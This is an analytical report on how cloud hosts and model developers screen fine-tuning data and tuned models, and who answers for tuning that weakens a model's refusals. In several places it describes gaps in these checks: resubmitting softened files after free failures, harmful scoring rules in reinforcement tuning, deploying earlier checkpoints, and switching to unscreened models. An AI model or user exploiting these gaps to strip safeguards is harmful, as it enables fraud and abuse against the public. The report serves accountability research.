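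The message doesn't say who runs the tests either, only that they are "automated tests". AWS's Service Terms of 11 May (AWS, 2026) allow it to share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, but not the customer's content. This suggests that AWS runs the tests itself, perhaps to criteria that Anthropic supplied. If so, AWS does the screening to a standard set by Anthropic's policy. The documentation presents neither company as answerable for what the tests miss.

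It is also unclear whether similar tests cover other models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* (July 2026) lists 15 models that customers can tune. Seven are Amazon's, seven are Meta's and one is Anthropic's. The error message names only Anthropic. Other developers also have terms, which customers accept when they use the models. For example, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* links to a licence for each of Alibaba Cloud's Qwen models. AWS may screen tuning jobs for these models without publishing a separate error message, but the page gives outsiders no basis for assuming that anyone checks the data.

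In February 2026, AWS announced that it had extended reinforcement fine-tuning to Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. With this method, the model produces several responses to each prompt and learns from feedback on them. The training file needs no example answers, so the harmful influence could lie in the scoring. A scoring rule that rewarded compliance with dangerous requests might weaken the model's refusals even if every prompt looked acceptable on its own, and a check designed for example answers would miss it.

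Even for Anthropic's models, there may no longer be any tuning jobs to check. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that tuning was generally available for Claude 3 Haiku, a small, fast model. In July 2026 it was still the only Claude model on AWS's list for tuning, and customers could tune it only in the Oregon region. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* (November 2026) records that the model reached its end of life in most regions, including Oregon, on 10 September, after which requests to it fail. Six other regions kept it until 13 or 27 November, but none of them was on the July list.

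If AWS has not added a newer Claude model since July, customers can no longer tune any Claude model through Bedrock's standard fine-tuning, and the only content check that the troubleshooting page describes applies to a model they cannot tune.

### What the contract commits each side to

An error message reports that a job has failed, but it doesn't commit Amazon to running the test on the next job. The Service Terms are more likely to contain such a commitment, because they are part of the customer's contract.

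The clause on abuse detection makes it optional, as does most of the documentation. AWS writes that Bedrock "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms designed to detect harmful content". Unlike the Bedrock page, the clause doesn't focus on requests and images, so it seems broad enough to let AWS screen training files, though it doesn't require AWS to do so. The wording was the same in the version of 8 August (AWS, 2025), so the contract became no firmer in the nine months between the two versions. The clause on customising models did not change either. It gives the customer exclusive use of the tuned model and restricts AWS's access to it, but sets no conditions on the content of the training data.

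AWS has wider powers over anything a customer stores. If it reasonably believes that content breaks the law or a material term of the agreement, it "will notify" the customer. If the customer doesn't remove the content within two business days, AWS may remove it, and it can act without prior notice when the content is illegal. These powers appear to cover training files in an S3 bucket. The promise to notify is firm, but it applies only once AWS suspects a problem, and the clause doesn't require AWS to look for one.

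The terms place stricter obligations on the customer. Customers must give AWS information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to verify compliance. They must use AI services in line with the law and AWS's Responsible AI Policy. They must also comply with the technical documentation, which may turn the advice on the troubleshooting page into a duty. A customer who tuned Claude on data that broke Anthropic's policies would arguably have broken AWS's terms too. That clause does not oblige AWS to carry out the checks that its documentation describes.

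In its Responsible AI Policy, last updated on 13 January, AWS (2025) forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality". Tuning a model to remove its refusals seems to break this rule, though the policy doesn't mention tuning or training data. A firm that weakened its model's refusals by accident would not break the rule, because it requires intent. The policy makes customers and their users responsible for all decisions and actions based on their use of the services. AWS "may investigate and enforce" violations.

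The policy requires some customers to do testing that could reveal accidental damage to a model. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnoses or hiring, must evaluate the risks and carry out suitable testing. A hospital that tuned a model to help with diagnosis would therefore have to test it, but a firm that tuned a chatbot for customer support might not, even though tuning could remove its model's refusals in the same way.

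AWS can specify exactly who bears a loss when it chooses to. For Nova and certain other services, it promises to defend customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, and to pay any final judgment or settlement. This does not apply if the customer tuned the model and the infringement would not have happened without that tuning. Between August 2025 and May 2026, AWS added Nova Forge models to the list of covered services. These models are customised by definition, so customers are covered only for infringement that their own changes did not cause.

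This arrangement comes close to the standard for public accountability because it names the party that pays, uses binding language and attaches money to the outcome. But it protects the customer and covers copyright and similar claims, so a person defrauded through a tuned model gets nothing from it.

The terms also affect whether outsiders can check AWS's work. They let customers evaluate the services and publish the results if they include everything needed to replicate the test. A researcher could in principle send Bedrock a range of harmful files and report which ones it accepted, much as Qi and colleagues did with OpenAI's service. But publishing the results would seem to require releasing the harmful files, which a careful researcher may not want to do. The researcher might also worry about the ban on circumventing safety filters, since the policy states no exception for safety research.

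### Bedrock tuning compared with a customer's own SageMaker job

Customers who want more control can train on SageMaker. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes ready-made recipes for customising three Nova models by further pre-training, supervised fine-tuning or alignment. Alignment usually means training a model to behave as people want, including which requests it refuses, so customers have direct access to the kind of training that produces refusals. They can then deploy the customised model on Bedrock.

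AWS makes nearly the same privacy promise for custom Nova models from SageMaker as for models tuned on Bedrock. The customer has exclusive use of them, and AWS accesses them only when needed to run the service or comply with the law. The abuse detection clauses differ more, because Bedrock's applies to the whole service and SageMaker's applies only when a customer deploys a Nova Forge model on SageMaker Inference. SageMaker's clause is also weaker than the documentation, since under it deployment "may use" the mechanisms that, according to the April page, AWS "implements".

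The SageMaker terms contain no similar clause for a Nova model from an ordinary training job, or for an open-weight model that a customer trains with its own code. Bedrock's clause should apply once the customer moves the model to Bedrock. On SageMaker, only the general rules on unlawful content and responsible use apply, and these let AWS decide whether to investigate.

The SageMaker terms restrict the content of datasets that customers send to SageMaker Ground Truth's public workforce to be labelled for training. Customers may not include personal data, and they must mark any adult content. These conditions protect the people in the data and the workers who have to look at it, but they don't deal with the effect of the examples on a model.

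AWS would also find a customer's own training job on SageMaker harder to screen than a Bedrock customisation job. On Bedrock, the customer tells AWS which file holds the training examples, which must be in a set format. On SageMaker, the customer's code can read data in almost any form or generate it during training, so a check on stored files could miss what the model learns from.

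## Microsoft's and Google's documentation

Microsoft describes its check on training data more fully than AWS does. It names the kinds of harm it looks for, quotes the error messages and explains what happens to the customer's bill. But this description is on a page about tuning, separate from the page that divides AI duties between Microsoft and its customers. Google doesn't mention a check on tuning data in its pages on shared responsibility, responsible AI and abuse monitoring.

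### Microsoft's three layers

In the June 2026 version of its page on shared responsibility for AI, Microsoft divides the work into three layers. The AI platform is the model and the computers that run it. The AI application is the program that passes requests to the model and shows people the answers. AI usage is what people do with the application. If a hospital uses a tuned model to write discharge letters, the platform is the model and the Microsoft servers that run it, the application is the letter-writing tool, and the usage is what doctors do with the tool.

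As with older cloud services, the customer's share of responsibility depends on the kind of service it buys, and a diagram on the page shows the split for each. Under the page's general rule, whoever performs a task is responsible for its security, although a provider may let customers adjust some controls through settings.

Microsoft lists training data among the things to safeguard in the platform layer, along with the infrastructure and the model's weights. Like AWS's planning matrix, this treats training data as an asset to protect. The safety system Microsoft describes for this layer filters the instructions people send to the model and the content it generates. It covers problems such as hate speech and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but not the examples a model learns from. For the application layer, Microsoft calls for a system that inspects the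 text going to the model and its exchanges with plugins and data sources. For usage, it recommends updating acceptable use policies and teaching staff about AI-based attacks.

The general rule doesn't clearly assign responsibility for tuning, because the customer chooses the examples but Microsoft runs the training. Microsoft also writes that "a safety system must be built" without saying who must build it, though it adds that its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models, already has one.

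Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products such as Copilot and to move to a service such as Azure OpenAI if those don't meet their needs. It advises only organisations with deep expertise in data science and in the security, privacy and ethics of AI to build custom models. Microsoft doesn't explain whether tuning a model counts as building one. Azure OpenAI offers tuning, which suggests that tuning doesn't count. But tuning produces a new model, and Google Cloud (2025), in a security paper for its customers, counts it as a way to "create" one.

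How much a host can reasonably expect of a customer depends partly on the customer's expertise. An organisation with deep expertise could judge a training file for itself, but Microsoft doesn't market tuning only to experts. When it added open-weight models to Foundry's tuning service, Microsoft promised the "same low friction experience as OpenAI". In its May 2026 tuning guide, Microsoft tells customers without a dataset that Foundry can generate one. A customer who accepts supplies examples it didn't write and may never read closely.

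### The check on training data

Microsoft announced its two safety checks along with tuning for GPT-4, and wrote that it wanted to prevent "bad actors" from deliberately adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. The checks therefore address hostile customers, whom the older division of security duties did not cover.

The first check runs automatically while the service imports the customer's file, before training begins. If the file exceeds the set severity for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, or self-harm, the customer sees a message that "the provided training data failed RAI [responsible AI] checks for harm types", according to the November 2025 version of Microsoft's safety evaluation page. The message lists the relevant categories and then asks the customer to fix the data and try again.

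Microsoft runs the check in a private workspace dedicated to the customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure OpenAI resource, and doesn't store training data as part of the evaluation. This partly answers Qi and colleagues' privacy objection, since the check doesn't leave behind a second copy of the customer's file.

Microsoft doesn't charge for a failed job, which is fair to a firm that included abusive messages by accident. But this also suits a malicious customer, who can submit a file, learn which categories it triggered, soften the wording and resubmit it. Microsoft doesn't mention a limit on attempts or a penalty for repeated failures on this page. Its abuse monitoring might catch such a customer later, but *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* (February 2025 version) describes that monitoring as a review of prompts and completions (the model's outputs), so it would start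 only once the tuned model was in use.

Microsoft gives a more recent account in its transparency note for Azure OpenAI (April 2026 version), which describes what the models can do and where they fail. The company repeats that it has "implemented additional evaluation steps" to detect harmful content in the training and outputs of tuned models, and that customers cannot modify the thresholds.

In the note, Microsoft also warns that a model can inherit harmful content such as stereotypes from its training data. It advises that customers "should carefully select and pre-process their data", and runs its own check for harmful content. But it gives customers a firm duty over personal or otherwise protected information, which they "are responsible for removing".

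Microsoft writes in the note that a customer's training data "is not available to Microsoft". This seems to contradict the check, because the service has to read the examples to screen them. Microsoft also lists training and validation data among the data it processes. The phrase probably means that Microsoft's staff can't browse the files or use them for other purposes.

### The test on the finished model

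For the simulated conversations that test a tuned model, Microsoft uses the same approach as for its base models, and it scores the answers with Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics. The documentation for tools that customers can run themselves gives an idea of how this works. In those tools, Microsoft uses one GPT-4o model to attack the application under test and another to label the results, with content risks running from "very low" to "high". Microsoft then calculates a defect rate, which is roughly

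$$\text{defect rate} = \frac{\text{responses with undesired content}}{\text{all responses tested}}$$

The test on tuned models presumably uses a similar figure, but Microsoft doesn't publish the "acceptable rate" above which it blocks deployment. If the limit were 5%, a model that answered harmfully 4% of the time would pass, and the service would log the same result as for a model that never answered harmfully.

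A customer whose model fails sees the message "This model is unable to be deployed", the categories that scored too high, and a request to review the training data and resubmit the job. The customer has to work out which examples caused the failure. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run in this case either.

Microsoft opens the page by listing manipulation, human-like behaviour and privacy problems among the risks of tuned models, but the test's four categories cover none of these. Customers who want to check for other risks have to test the model themselves. In the transparency note, Microsoft stresses the importance of evaluating tuned models and presents a tool for it, Azure OpenAI Evaluation, but that tool doesn't support risk and safety metrics. Customers need Foundry's separate safety evaluators for those.

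Microsoft's system saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training. According to the company's May 2026 guide, a customer can deploy any of the three most recent checkpoints once a job finishes. The safety page describes a test of "the resulting model" and doesn't mention the two earlier checkpoints, so it is unclear whether a customer whose final model failed could deploy one of those instead.

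The service logs only the final verdict, so someone investigating a later fraud could learn from the log that Microsoft had passed the model, but could not see the scores or simulated conversations behind that decision. The training file would help, but the customer can delete it by following instructions in the guide. Keeping so little data protects customers' privacy, but makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the check malfunctioned or the harm fell outside its categories.

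### How the screening appears to customers

Two posts on Microsoft's support forum describe the data check from the customer's side. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes trying to tune GPT-4o on conversations that included dialogue from films and television. Microsoft's check rejected the data for violence. Cohen then ran every message through OpenAI's own moderation tool, removed each conversation that contained a flagged message, and submitted the rest. The job failed with the same error.

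Cohen suspected that Microsoft and OpenAI apply different standards. That may be right, but the code in the post allows other explanations. It sets a very strict threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, so it removes only the messages that OpenAI's tool flags outright. It also checks each message separately, while Microsoft's error refers to harmful lines, and a line in a training file holds a whole conversation. Whatever the reason, passing OpenAI's moderation tool did not guarantee that the data would pass Microsoft's check.

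Cohen also complained that the service didn't show which rows were at fault. By February 2025 the message was a little more informative. The one Ayala received included "violence (70)", where 70 is apparently the number of flagged lines, and had a place for line numbers, although the post doesn't show any. It referred to the validation file, the examples a customer sets aside to measure progress during training. A model doesn't learn from those examples, so harmful text in them can't weaken its safeguards directly. Microsoft may screen them because they usually come from the same source as the training data.

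Ayala's organisation had approval to modify content filters, but that approval probably can't extend to this check. According to Microsoft's safety page, the thresholds for tuning "aren't tied to" the customer's own filter settings. This rigidity makes the check useful against a malicious customer, but it also means that a legitimate purpose makes no difference to the result. AWS can at least consider a customer's purpose when asked to adjust Nova's moderation.

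The conflict will probably recur, because Microsoft encourages projects that lead to it. In its overview of tuning for Foundry's older portal (May 2026 version), Microsoft suggests GPT-4.1-mini as a starting point for tasks such as content moderation. To learn to recognise violent posts, a model needs examples of them. Microsoft also recommends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to improve safety. The rejected answers may well be harmful, and a check that did not distinguish them from the preferred ones could block a job meant to make the model safer.

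The two complaints show that the check stopped customers' jobs in October 2024 and February 2025, but they can't be used to estimate how often it rejects legitimate data, since customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post.

### Which models the checks cover

The safety page names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. By May 2026, Microsoft's tuning guide also listed three GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini, GPT-5 and four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. At the end of that month, Microsoft announced that reinforcement tuning for GPT-5 was generally available, though access was still restricted.

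The checks probably extend to the newer OpenAI models. In its April 2026 transparency note, which covers the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series, Microsoft says the checks apply to "advanced fine-tuned models" and doesn't limit them to the older three. The tuning guide also mentions "safety evaluations" for paused jobs, and customers can pause jobs only for OpenAI models. But Microsoft doesn't define "advanced", so a customer tuning the small GPT-4.1-nano can't be certain that they apply.

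If the test on the finished model covers reinforcement tuning, it could detect damage from a harmful scoring rule, which a check on example text could miss.

These documents don't establish that either check applies to the open-weight models. The transparency note concerns Azure OpenAI models. The guide describes automatic checks on uploaded files for all models, but only of format, encoding and size. The lack of any mention of a content check is weak evidence that open-weight models don't have one, because the guide doesn't mention the check for OpenAI models either, and Microsoft documents that check elsewhere. gpt-oss-20b is especially hard to classify, because OpenAI developed it and the transparency note covers the larger gpt-oss-120b, but the guide groups gpt-oss-20b with open-source models from other companies.

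Others' descriptions of the safety page don't make clear whether its checks cover only OpenAI's models. Open Skill Index's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, a third-party listing from April 2026, places the page with the OpenAI pages in the documentation for the older portal, but labels it as guidance for tuning "Foundry models", which would include other developers' models. If the checks cover only OpenAI's models, a customer whose file failed with GPT-4.1 could submit it for Llama on the same platform.

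Customers of Microsoft's older portal can also tune models on "managed compute", for which they supply their own virtual machines, instead of using "serverless" tuning, which runs on Microsoft's capacity. Managed compute offers more models and more control but excludes OpenAI's models. The customer does much of the managing, and Microsoft writes of models deployed this way that "you manage the infrastructure". Managed compute resembles AWS's SageMaker, and a host would probably find the data just as hard to screen.

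The same overview lists Phi-4 among the models customers can tune. Microsoft both develops and hosts Phi-4, so it can't leave safeguards to another company. In the overview, Microsoft doesn't mention safety checks for any model, including the OpenAI models it does check.

### Google's pages on the former Vertex AI

Google's counterpart to Foundry was Vertex AI until April 2026, when the company turned it into Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as Dooskin (2026), in *Securing the Agentic Era*, reported. In the June 2026 version of the platform's shared responsibility page, Google Cloud takes on three duties: protecting the infrastructure, securing the platform and maintaining compliance with data protection law. Customers have five:

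- keep Google's prebuilt containers and machine images up to date
- manage access to their data and services
- write secure applications and test them for vulnerabilities
- monitor those applications for security incidents and report incidents to Google as necessary
- comply with the laws that apply to their business, on which Google calls them the expert.

The page covers training as well as use, since Google writes that it secures the infrastructure on which customers "build, train, and deploy" their models. But the duties concern intruders, faulty software and legal compliance. Google doesn't mention harmful tuning data or ask anyone to check what a model learns. The closest duty is to obey the law, which would cover a training file that is illegal to possess but would not obviously cover lawful, everyday examples that happened to weaken a model's refusals.

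On its responsible AI page (September 2026 version), Google Cloud discusses tuning and treats the data as a matter of quality. It warns that inaccurate data can make a model perform poorly or produce false answers, and that a model can amplify biases in its training data. For a specialised field, Google recommends tuning on data from that field, with meaningful human supervision where people's rights are at stake.

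Google adds that customers "remain responsible" for following its Acceptable Use Policy, its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and its service terms. It recommends that they assess their application's security risks, test its safety, configure filters if necessary, gather feedback from users and monitor content. A safety test could reveal damage from tuning only if the customer ran it on the tuned model, and Google doesn't tell customers to repeat the test after tuning. Google also says its safety classifiers don't run when an input or output exceeds the model's length limit, which leaves a gap in the filtering.

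Google monitors for abuse while a model is in use. According to the August 2026 version of Google Cloud's abuse monitoring page, Google "uses automated safety classifiers" to detect policy violations. If the classifiers find suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 90 days. Employees may then read the flagged prompts and contact the customer, and serious or repeated abuse may lead to suspension. The responsible AI page is less definite, describing processes that "may be utilized" to help detect abuse.

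Google exempts customers with a separate Google Cloud Master Agreement from prompt logging by default, and other customers can apply to opt out. These exemptions protect confidential business data, but they leave Google with less to examine if an exempt customer misuses a model.

Google applies stricter rules to models it designates as "Advanced AI", which in August 2026 included every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. It logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and someone with authority to bind the customer must accept an addendum before a project can use the models. Anthropic also requires customers using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let Google share this data with it. In a different version of the page, Google Cloud gives model developers a larger role, writing that "Google and Model Providers" both run the tools that analyse the logs.

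The addendum shows that a developer and a host can make close monitoring a condition of access. The monitoring covers prompts and responses, but the page doesn't mention tuning data. Google writes that it uses the monitoring systems to enforce Anthropic's terms. On Bedrock, an AWS error message indicated that AWS had also tested training data against those terms.

Google may check training data even though these three pages don't mention it. AWS's abuse detection pages also omit the check that its troubleshooting page mentions, and Google could describe one in a Gemini tuning guide, the Prohibited Use Policy or its service terms. But the three pages give customers no reason to assume that Google will catch harmful examples for them. Customers who choose to run the moderation scan that Kaganovich and colleagues described in 2024 could find some themselves.

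### The two companies on the four questions

The table applies the four questions to Microsoft's statements about tuning OpenAI models and to Google's three pages.

| Question | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Microsoft checks the data and the finished model. Customers should select and prepare their data carefully. | Google monitors use. Customers follow the policies and test their own applications. |
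| Does the text cover training data? | Yes, for four categories of harm | Only as a matter of quality and bias. Abuse monitoring covers prompts and, for some models, responses. |
| "Does" or "may"? | Firm about running the checks, but they only "help detect and prevent" harm | Firm about using classifiers on one page. Logging, review and suspension are mostly optional. |
| Can outsiders check, and what follows a failure? | Customers can see whether a file or model fails, but not the thresholds. The pages set no penalty for Microsoft if a check misses something. | Anyone can report suspected abuse through a form. The pages describe no data check to test and set no penalty for Google. |

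Microsoft comes closer to public accountability because it has named itself as the party that screens the data. It is also well placed to screen it, because it says it doesn't share customers' content with model providers, so OpenAI presumably can't inspect a training file that a customer uploads to Azure. But the shared responsibility page doesn't mention the checks, so a customer who reads only its text wouldn't learn that Microsoft has accepted this task.

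Microsoft's statements are also specific enough for outsiders to test. A researcher could submit files of increasing severity and record which ones failed, and Microsoft would not charge for the failures. Finding out what the check misses would be harder, because a file that got through would create a harmful model. Microsoft's code of conduct also applies to tuned models, according to its transparency note, so the experiment would have to comply with it.

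The penalties on both companies' pages apply to customers, who may face a failed job, a blocked model or a suspended account. Microsoft's promise may also be less durable than its wording suggests, because the November 2025 page still labelled the safety evaluation a "preview", more than a year after Cohen's job had failed the data check.

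## What model developers and hosts of open-weight models say

A customer who tunes a model on a cloud platform usually has to follow the developer's rules as well as the host's. Most of the developers' rules concern how people use a model, and they make the customer responsible for following them. OpenAI also tests the models that customers tune on its own service, but it is closing that service to new jobs.

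### How a developer's rules reach the customer

Developers set most of their conditions in an acceptable use policy. Publishing a policy doesn't bind anyone by itself. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers make their policies legally binding by including them in terms of service or the model's licence.

A model developer's terms of service can bind a customer even when another company runs the model. Anthropic sells the Claude models on Bedrock, and customers accept its commercial terms, which AWS publishes, by using one of them. These customers therefore have agreements with both Anthropic and AWS, though only AWS runs the computers. AWS sells the Qwen models directly, and customers accept Alibaba Cloud's licence in addition to AWS's own terms.

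An open-weight model's licence comes with its weights, so anyone who downloads the model or tunes it through a host takes on the developer's conditions, even if they never deal with the developer. Hosts also make the customer responsible for following each model's licence.

Neither route deals well with training data. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* points out that these policies restrict the content people generate, whereas policies for older technologies focused on what people put in. A customer whose model writes malware clearly breaks a rule against generating it, but it is less clear whether uploading a file of malware examples breaks that rule. A firm that accidentally weakens its model's refusals may not have generated anything forbidden.

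### Anthropic's terms for cloud customers

Anthropic's commercial terms for Bedrock, dated 18 August 2025, require customers and their users to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Customers must decide whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. Anthropic may suspend customers it reasonably believes are breaking the policy.

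The terms also require the customer to defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to "Inputs or other data provided by Customer" and to pay any resulting judgment. A training file would almost certainly count as such data. If someone lost money to a fraudulent message from a tuned Claude model and sued Anthropic, the customer would normally bear the cost, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. The terms cap most liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to this obligation.

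This gives a solvent firm a strong reason to check its training file, but gives no such reason to a fraudster who is penniless or can't be traced. The promise only moves costs between the customer and Anthropic, so it gives the victim no new right to compensation. If the two companies disagree about who should have checked the data, they must generally settle it through arbitration, without a jury, and outsiders would be less likely to learn the result than if the case went to court.

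Anthropic covers tuning in its *Service Specific Terms*, a separate document that is part of the same agreement. In a copy from 12 June 2026, Anthropic classes training data as the customer's content. It also confirms that tuning through its services doesn't break its general ban on using them to train models, as long as the training is solely for the customer's use of those services. The clause doesn't require either side to check the data for harmful examples.

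In the same copy, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and says its technology gives it no access to the content customers keep there. Under those terms, Anthropic could not have inspected a training file on Bedrock, so AWS presumably ran the tests that led to its error message about Anthropic's terms.

Another version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, undated but probably later, lets Anthropic keep and review inputs, outputs and "other data regarding Customer's use" of models it designates as "Covered Models", including on other companies' clouds. This overrides any promise that Anthropic will not retain the customer's data.

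The exception might extend to training files, because Anthropic counts these as customer content, which the Bedrock terms define as inputs and outputs together. But Anthropic would first have to allow customers to tune a Covered Model, and even then the clause says only that it "may" carry out reviews.

### Licences for Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss

Meta lets customers tune its Llama models, including for languages it doesn't officially support, as long as they comply with the relevant Llama licence and acceptable use policy.

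The conditions specific to tuned models mostly concern attribution. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to tune or improve a model, and then distributes that model or makes it available, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. They must also include a copyright notice with any copies of Llama they distribute. The Llama 3.2 licence has the same two conditions.

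The naming rule helps slightly with accountability, because an outsider can tell which company developed the original of a tuned model. But the name doesn't show who tuned the model or on what data, and the rule doesn't cover a model that a firm keeps to itself. These clauses don't commit Meta to checking anyone's training data. Meta wouldn't normally receive that data, since customers send it to a host or keep it on their own machines.

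Google's original rules for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, cover tuned versions more directly. The *Gemma Terms of Use* allow people who modify a model to add their own conditions, as long as these don't conflict with Google's. The terms also incorporate a list of prohibited uses. Under the February 2024 version of that list, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, customers may not use Gemma or "Model Derivatives" for those purposes, "nor allow others to" do so.

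Under that last condition, a software firm that tunes Gemma and offers the result to the public has some responsibility for its users' conduct as well as its own. But the prohibitions concern uses, such as generating infringing content or helping with illegal activity. If the firm accidentally weakened the model's refusals, it would not obviously break the policy until someone used the model for a prohibited purpose. It is also debatable whether a firm "allows" a use it failed to foresee.

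Google has since changed its approach, releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google praises the licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute a model to include the licence and mark the files they changed, but it doesn't restrict what anyone uses the model for. It also disclaims warranties and most of the developer's liability. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the same licence, with a separate usage policy.

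Under Apache 2.0 alone, a customer who removes a model's refusals doesn't break the licence, and the developer has no duty to look at the training data. The customer must still obey the law and the rules of any host it uses. This may differ little in practice from the older Gemma terms, because Google would have struggled to enforce those against someone running a model on private machines. But a developer that adopts Apache 2.0 without a binding use policy can no longer treat misuse as a breach of its licence.

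Thinking Machines Lab, which develops AI models and runs a tuning platform called Tinker, addresses the loss of safeguards more directly. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated on 15 July, applies to the company's own model weights and to modified versions. It forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" in a model in order to do something the policy prohibits.

Deliberately tuning a model to stop refusing to write scam messages would seem to break this rule. Losing those refusals by accident probably would not break it, or AWS's ban on circumventing safety filters. However, anyone who offers the model to the public must tell users about its known material limitations and risks, which would include any such damage the customer had discovered. The rule doesn't require customers to test for damage.

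### OpenAI's checks on its own service

OpenAI both develops and hosts the GPT models tuned on its service, so it can't leave safety checks to another company. It also knows how it trained the original model to refuse. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI says it runs checks on its own models, "including all fine-tuned models".

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to training on example answers, describes the test in a version published after the wind-down began in May 2026. Once a job finishes, OpenAI assesses the tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories. Each has a pass threshold, and if too many of the model's answers fail in any one category, "OpenAI blocks the fine-tuned model from deployment".

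OpenAI has two categories each for hate, self-harm and sexual content, subjects that Microsoft also tests on Azure. One of the sexual content categories concerns minors. Other categories go beyond Microsoft's four. The "illicit" category covers advice on committing illegal acts, with shoplifting as the example, and would probably catch instructions for fraud or malware, two of the weak spots that Qi and colleagues found. OpenAI also has categories for propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks its policies, but defines them so briefly that an outsider can't tell exactly what would fail.

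A customer whose model fails OpenAI's test receives a message listing the categories it failed and can retrieve the detailed results through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to change before retraining. It refers customers to its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, for ideas about further training data. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations, because its test may not cover everything that matters for a particular application.

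OpenAI says that it assesses and blocks the model itself, and it doesn't reserve the right to skip the test. Customers can see their own results, but OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds in the guide or set any consequence for itself if a dangerous model passes. As on Azure, it is unclear whether the test covers the earlier checkpoints that customers can use.

OpenAI's guide sets the minimum training file size at ten examples, as many as Qi and colleagues needed in 2023. If a customer repeated their experiment now, the test on the finished model should be able to catch the result, but the guide doesn't describe any check that would stop the file from entering training.

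Customers' complaints suggest that OpenAI rejects some files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported an "unsafe training file" error on jobs for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. The customer insisted the content complied with OpenAI's policies, mentioned many similar threads and asked what triggered the error. Another complaint in the thread was that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after a customer prepared it.

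The error's wording suggests a check on the data itself, separate from the 13-category test. But forum posts can't establish what the check looks for, whether it covers every job or how often it is wrong. They are weaker evidence than AWS's troubleshooting page, where the host itself published the error message. OpenAI appears to have screened training data, though its guide doesn't commit it to doing so.

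The two kinds of rejection can also be hard for customers to predict. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the customer whose unchanged dataset began to fail was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into a plan for analysing it. That task gives no obvious reason for a safety failure. OpenAI advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs, which suggests that the fault lay at least partly in the test.

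### The end of self-serve tuning at OpenAI

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down self-serve tuning, which customers can use without a special arrangement. A version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* from after 20 July 2026 lists three stages of the wind-down.

| Date | Who loses the ability to start tuning jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had not previously tuned a model on the platform |
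| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A customer who quoted the company's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, but neither the quoted passages nor the schedule gives a reason.

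The choice of models is shrinking too. The tuning guide lists GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, but OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and customers' tuned versions of it for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were due to be shut down the same day, so researchers can no longer use the service to repeat the 2023 experiment on that model.

OpenAI has also withdrawn a tool that customers might have used for their own testing. In the guide, OpenAI advises customers to set up evaluations before tuning and links to instructions. But on 3 June it announced that its Evals platform would become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November. It recommends moving to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. Customers who can still tune until January therefore need a different tool to follow the guide's advice.

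After 6 January, the self-serve platform will produce no new models for the 13-category test to examine. This removes a documented check by a company that was both developer and host. Failing any one category was enough to block a model. Microsoft still documents its own checks on OpenAI models tuned through Azure, but they cover fewer categories.

The wind-down also limits outside scrutiny. Qi and colleagues could test OpenAI's safeguards in 2023 because anyone could pay for a tuning job. Since May, a research group that had never used the service has not been able to. The older tuned models remain in use, and OpenAI doesn't say in the guide whether it retests them after they pass.

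### Three hosts of open-weight models

Together AI, Thinking Machines Lab and Databricks host tuning for models that other companies developed. Their documents give the customer most of the responsibility, and none of those described below commits the host to screening training data for harmful content.

Together AI's model library includes the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Its terms of service, updated on 19 May 2026, make customers responsible for complying with the terms of each third-party model. If those terms conflict with Together AI's own, the model's terms prevail. A customer who switches from Llama to Gemma 4 could therefore move from Meta's use policy to a licence with no restrictions on use, while Together AI's own rules would stay the same.

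Those rules make the customer responsible for all content it provides and all output it receives. They prohibit obscene or unlawful material and anything that encourages crime. Under them, Together "may monitor" use of the service to check compliance, and may suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm to a third party.

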